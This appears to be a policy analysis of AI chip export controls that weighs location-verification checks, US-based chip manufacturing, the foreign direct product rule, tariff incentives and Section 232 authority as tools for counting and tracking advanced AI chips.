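The comparison with Clipper fits some features better than others. Clipper was designed to give the government access to private data. A location check only requires the chip to sign and return a random number, using a key it already holds. The check adds code that attackers could target, but it gives them far less power than a remote kill switch, which a hacker or a hostile official could use to shut down thousands of machines. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. That makes abuse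 harder but doesn't protect against a flaw in the code, so Nvidia's objection to kill switches is much stronger than the case against location checks.

On privacy, the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the act, replies that delay-based checks do not enable government surveillance. That is a fair description of the signal, which reveals nothing about a customer's models or data, but a central record of where every exported AI chip is and who uses it is more sensitive. Foreign governments may not want the US government to know where their data centres are, and the record would be useful to a thief or a hostile army.

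Tracking could also drive buyers to other suppliers. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials object to tracking, but Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China.

Location tracking could increase chip sales in some countries if it persuaded Washington to allow more exports there. Supporters of the act that would require tracking say it would let companies sell to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia without fear that the chips would end up in China. Companies that back the act reject the claim that it would hurt American exports, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The alternative to tracking may well be a broader restriction. On 17 November the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to South-East Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Nvidia had warned in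 July that such restrictions could have "a material impact" on its business. A location check would not fully address the department's concern, because Chinese companies can rent chips that never leave Malaysia.

Neither side has good evidence yet about how foreign customers would react to compulsory tracking. The first good evidence will come from Nvidia's neocloud customers, who must now accept the software or find another supplier.

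## Would production in the United States make those schemes easier?

American factories would make it easier for US officials to count AI chips and inspect how companies make them. The factories would help much less with location checks and other features, because American designers already control most of those, whichever foundry they use. Production in the United States could even be a disadvantage for an agreement with China. This account is current to 4 December 2026.

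### What inspectors could do in Arizona

Congress could require every chip plant in the country to keep records of wafers, test results and finished chips, and to admit inspectors at short notice. Courts could fine companies that refused and imprison managers who falsified the records. American officials can ask TSMC for the same access in Taiwan, but they need the consent of the company or the Taiwanese government.

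Audits are more effective at short notice. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the House version of the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, because owners who know the date can move incriminating items before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound and applies to factories as well as data centres.

American factory owners also have some legal protection against inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if an owner refuses them entry. Courts make exceptions for a few closely regulated businesses, such as mines and gun dealers, but chipmaking is not an established exception. Officials can get a warrant for a routine inspection fairly easily, so the requirement would delay inspections more than prevent them.

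Moving a factory to the United States does not by itself create a duty to report. The House text that Rehman quotes covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, so it would not require a security mechanism for a chip that goes from a plant in Arizona to a data centre in Ohio.

American plants are also less exposed to war. In its finding on chips, as summarised in the Federal Register, Commerce warns that a supply chain disruption "could strain the United States' industrial and military capabilities". A blockade of Taiwan would also keep inspectors away from most of the world's advanced chip production, and if China took the island it might get the factories' records. A plant in Arizona could keep working under American supervision, at least until it ran out of imported materials.

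### How American law already reaches foreign factories

The United States does not need a factory on its own soil to regulate what the factory sells. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export controls apply to some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, in the version dated November 2024, contain several forms of the rule. The one for AI chips has two tests:

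- **Product:** The chip is of a controlled type, and either it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or it comes from a plant with essential equipment that is. Testing equipment can count as essential.
- **Destination:** The seller knows that the chip is going to one of a list of countries that includes China and Russia, or to a company with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever that company takes delivery.

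Leading foundries all use American tools and software, so almost any advanced AI chip meets the first test. Fewer chips meet the second. This form of the rule does not apply if TSMC makes a chip for a German carmaker's data centre in Munich, but it does if the buyer is the Munich branch of a Chinese internet company. The seller would then normally need an American licence.

Another form of the rule applies to named companies. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security listed 13 Chinese entities that were developing advanced chips, and foundries have since needed a licence to send those entities the chips they order, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In December 2024 the Bureau created new forms of the rule for chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

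The rule has failed in at least one important case. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes how chips made by TSMC reached Huawei, which was already under restrictions. In January 2025 the United States responded by requiring foundries to check their customers more carefully. An inspector inside the factory might not have caught the problem, because the wafers were part of an ordinary order and the deception was about who they were for. The same deception could work at a plant in the United States.

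More fundamentally, the rule applies only to particular sales, so it cannot produce a complete count. For example, a chip that goes from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico and then to Ohio may not trigger it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have extended licensing to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. Commerce can also require record-keeping or inspections as a condition of a licence, but a foundry that sells only to allied countries may never need a licence.

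### Features mostly depend on the designer

The chip designer writes and signs the firmware for a location check, so Congress can order an American company to add one even if every factory is in Asia. Nvidia reportedly assured Representative Bill Foster that it could track its chips, and that assurance did not depend on having an American factory.

This argument is weaker for new circuits. Nvidia can put a security circuit in its design, but somebody has to check that the foundry printed that circuit and added nothing else. American officials could check this more thoroughly in Arizona, where they could supervise the production line and take samples. The argument doesn't apply to Huawei, which neither designs nor makes its chips under American law.

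### One chip, two supply chains

The table compares a typical 2026 supply chain for an Nvidia chip with an all-American one. The all-American chain is hypothetical, because American plants could not carry out all the main steps before 2028.

| Step | Who can count and inspect in the split chain | Who can count and inspect in the all-US chain | Who could alter the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and US officials | The same | Nvidia |
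| Wafer fabrication | TSMC and Taiwan's government | TSMC and US officials | The foundry, with difficulty |
| Memory | SK Hynix and South Korea's government | SK Hynix or Micron, and US officials | The memory maker |
| Packaging | TSMC or ASE, and Taiwan's government | TSMC or Amkor, and US officials | The packaging company, by adding or swapping a part |
| Server assembly | A contractor and Mexico's government | A contractor and US officials | The assembler, for example by replacing the network card |
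| Firmware | Nvidia | The same | Nvidia |
| Use | The data centre and its host government | The same | The data centre, by adding outside devices |

US production would let one government follow a chip from the wafer to the finished server. Suppose a foundry ships 10,200 good dies, and the packaging plant reports 10,000 finished chips and 150 ruined ones, leaving 50 dies unaccounted for. If both plants were in Arizona, one agency could demand both sets of records and search the scrap.

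Taiwan's government could do the same today for a chip that TSMC both fabricates and packages on the island. But if the foundry is in Arizona and the packaging plant is in Taiwan, each government can inspect only one of the two steps. Moving fabrication to the United States therefore makes counting chips harder until packaging moves too.

An all-American supply chain would also leave less evidence of where chips go. Chips and servers now cross several borders on their way to an American data centre, and each crossing creates a customs record. Analysts use trade statistics from Taiwan and Mexico to estimate what the United States receives. A chip that never left the country would have no customs record. Congress could require reports from factories instead, but a foreign government would have to rely on whatever the US government chose to share.

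The last row of the table is the most important for smuggling, and it is the same in both chains. Once a server reaches a buyer in Malaysia, it does not matter whether its chips came from Taiwan or Arizona.

### What if every bloc builds its own factories?

The first argument against moving production is that monitors might have too many places to watch. If Taiwan made nine million of the ten million AI chips the world produced in a year, monitors would get access to 90 percent of them by persuading one government. If production were instead split among Taiwan (five million), the United States (2.5 million), China (1.5 million), and South Korea and Japan (one million together), monitors would need the consent of five governments, and without China's they would miss 15 percent of the chips.

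Making chips in more than one country also reduces the pressure on a country to keep an agreement. A country that relies on Taiwanese chips could lose its supply if it breaks its promises. Once the United States can make its own chips from start to finish, other governments lose that leverage and may trust its promises less.

Most of this problem, however, has causes other than American tariffs. China is building a domestic chip industry because of its own policies and American export controls, and would probably continue even if every tariff disappeared. Tariffs mainly move production between Taiwan and the United States, and production that moves to Arizona usually stays with TSMC, which keeps much the same records there.

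More plants would not necessarily make the count less accurate either. If ten plants each miscount by 1 percent, the total is wrong by at most 1 percent. The main danger is a plant that refuses to admit monitors. Advanced plants all depend on a few toolmakers, above all ASML, so monitors could estimate such a plant's capacity from the machines it bought. That estimate would become less reliable as Chinese companies learned to make their own machines.

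### Would China trust a chip made in Arizona?

China already suspects that American chips contain backdoors, and an American factory would add another place where the US government could interfere. Recent events also make it harder for Nvidia to claim independence from Washington. In November 2026, its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after pressure from President Trump and his officials. "The board decided to do what we wanted to do," Trump told CNBC, according to The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO*. *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) groups this with the administration's involvement in Intel and U.S. Steel, and quotes an expert who calls the pattern "chaotic state capitalism".

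A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that a government with this much influence could also persuade Nvidia to sign a secret firmware update. That worry applies to Nvidia's chips wherever TSMC makes them, so keeping production in Taiwan would not remove it.

China may also have fewer American chips to verify. The Next Web reports that China has drafted a $295 billion data-centre plan that excludes Nvidia. If China carries it out, an agreement would need Huawei's chips to carry devices that Washington trusts, and making chips in Arizona would not by itself provide those devices.

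The United States could try to earn trust by admitting foreign inspectors to the plants that make verification devices. It has done something similar under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. But the 1998 law that implements the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection on national-security grounds, and the Senate insisted that inspectors send no samples abroad for analysis. Similar conditions would undermine a chip scheme, because Chinese experts would want to take devices home and dismantle them.

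A better option is to make the devices in a third country. A simple verification processor does not need TSMC's newest process, so the two governments could choose an older factory and both station inspectors there. American production would still help with chips that only the United States and its allies have to trust.

### Disputes with the allies who own the tools

A monitoring scheme would need South Korean memory makers to report their output, and Dutch and Japanese toolmakers to report their sales. The United States is pressuring all three countries. Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) reports that the tariffs proposed in November could cover about three-fifths of American imports. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned Samsung and SK Hynix to expect chip tariffs unless they expanded production in the United States, according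 to The Korea Daily's *US semiconductor tariffs* (2026). An ally that has just lost a tariff dispute with the United States may be reluctant to let American inspectors into its factories.

The Match Act, one of the bills in the pending defence package, goes further. Eastland reports that it would require the administration to hold talks with key allies for a set period and then impose American controls on their companies' sales. Capstone's *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* explains that the bill would use the foreign direct product rule to do this for immersion lithography machines, an older type that can still help make advanced chips. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year, so the Netherlands has a lot to lose.

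Heavy use of the rule could also weaken it, because a foreign toolmaker can escape some American controls by replacing American parts and software. ASML could not do this quickly, since it makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, but a smaller company might do so within a few years.

The administration has tried to keep the most important goods out of these disputes, and its November exemptions cover ASML's lithography machines, Mint reports. The US Trade Representative also intends to cap the new tariffs at the levels in existing trade deals, and Taiwan is confident of keeping its 15 percent rate, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. Congress has also softened the Match Act, whose latest version would require companies to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, which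 an earlier version would have banned.

Pressuring allies can also work. If the Match Act limited China's output of advanced chips, fewer chips would be missing from any register, which might be worth some resentment from the Dutch government. But a one-time restriction is easier to force on an ally than a permanent inspection scheme, which depends on the ally's officials doing careful work for years. Washington would do better to offer tariff relief in exchange for that work than to use all its bargaining power on new factories.

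### Tariff relief in return for records or features

Several proposals already make market access depend on something a government can check:

- **Annual reports:** CSIS proposes that companies exempt from a chip tariff report each year on where they buy their chips and what they invest in American manufacturing.
- **Matching production:** In 2025 the administration was reportedly considering a rule under which chipmakers would have to make one chip in the United States for each one they imported, or eventually pay duties of up to 100 percent. Tom's Hardware notes that the report did not explain how officials would count chips of very different value.
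- **Location checks for exports:** A draft posted by the House Rules Committee (2025) would require location verification before AI chips go abroad, and suggests that partner countries could then receive "streamlined and larger shipments".

The CSIS reports would show how much a company buys, but not where each chip goes. The matching rule could produce better records as a side effect, because officials would have to count chips by model to enforce it. The House draft would make chips with a security feature easier to export. None of the three would lower the import tariff on chips that have such a feature.

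The savings could be a strong incentive. If a location check and registration cost $300 per chip, an importer of 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would spend $30 million to avoid a 25 percent duty of $750 million. But the incentive would be large only if the president widened the tariff to include Blackwell chips.

The condition would also become less effective if the tariff succeeded in moving chip production to the United States. A company that makes its chips in Arizona pays no import duty on them, so it would have no reason to accept the condition. The government could avoid this by requiring any company that earns tariff relief by running an American plant to register the chips made there as well as those it imports.

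### Would Section 232 allow it? An analysis

No court has ruled on a security condition of this kind, so the answer has to come from the wording of the law and the January proclamation. The wording gives good support for requiring records and weaker support for requiring features.

Clause 4 of the proclamation lets the commerce secretary introduce "end-use certifications, or other administrative measures" to carry out the tariff. He could require an importer that claims the data-centre exemption to list the chips' serial numbers and the data centre's address, and to confirm a year later that the chips are still there. These requirements would directly test whether the importer qualifies for the exemption. Customs law already requires importers to keep many records for five years and penalises false statements, so the scheme would not need a new enforcement system.

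Tariff relief for chips with location verification is harder to justify. The secretary can exempt other "uses" that he thinks strengthen the American technology supply chain, but having a feature is not a use. The president could amend the proclamation to include features, since Section 232 lets him decide how to "adjust" imports. He would still have to connect the condition to the threat Commerce found, which is dependence on foreign factories, and a location check does not reduce that dependence.

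The government could argue that smuggled chips weaken the American supply chain by diverting scarce products to rivals. That argument is plausible, but a new investigation would be safer. Section 232 covers goods imported "under such circumstances" that they threaten national security, and Commerce could find that importing powerful chips without a way to trace them is such a circumstance. The president's lawyers could also point to the tariff on medicines, where relief depends partly on lower prices. That tariff shows how broadly the administration reads its powers, but a court might not agree with that reading.

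### Does a share of sales weaken the government's judgement?

The government collects the 25 percent duty on chips bound for China only if it allows the sales, which gives it a reason to approve them. In January, Trump said the tariff would raise revenue and that the United States would collect "25 per cent" of the value of chips that foreign buyers wanted, according to Gulf News' *Trump slaps 25% tariff on some semiconductor imports*.

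The amounts so far are too small to explain much. Two quarters of duty on Nvidia's sales would come to at most about $825 million, under 0.02 percent of the roughly $5 trillion the federal government collects in a year. The temptation would grow if Washington allowed sales of better chips. If Chinese companies bought $50 billion of American AI chips a year, a 25 percent duty on the full price would bring in $12.5 billion.

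The government's recent decisions do not settle the question. Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China, which gives up the revenue they could bring. Eastland reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the Commerce Department's November limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. But the United States collects no duty on chips shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, so restricting them cost the government no tariff revenue.

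The conflict could also affect smaller, less visible decisions. An official deciding whether a Chinese buyer's account of its customers is good enough has less reason to ask for more evidence if a refusal costs the government money. The same problem would arise if the government owned shares in chip companies. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could legislate on how much revenue or ownership stakes should count in export-control decisions.

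For the broader tariff, raising revenue also conflicts with reducing imports. According to Marketplace, the November tariffs are partly meant to replace revenue the government lost when the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs. A chip tariff that moved all production to the United States would collect nothing, so a government that came to rely on the revenue would have a reason to let imports continue.

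Congress could remove the conflict by abolishing the duty and keeping the laboratory test for China-bound chips. Or it could give the revenue from the duty to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau's budget was only about $190 million in fiscal 2024, so the revenue could pay for many more inspectors, but their jobs would then depend on the sales they were supposed to police.
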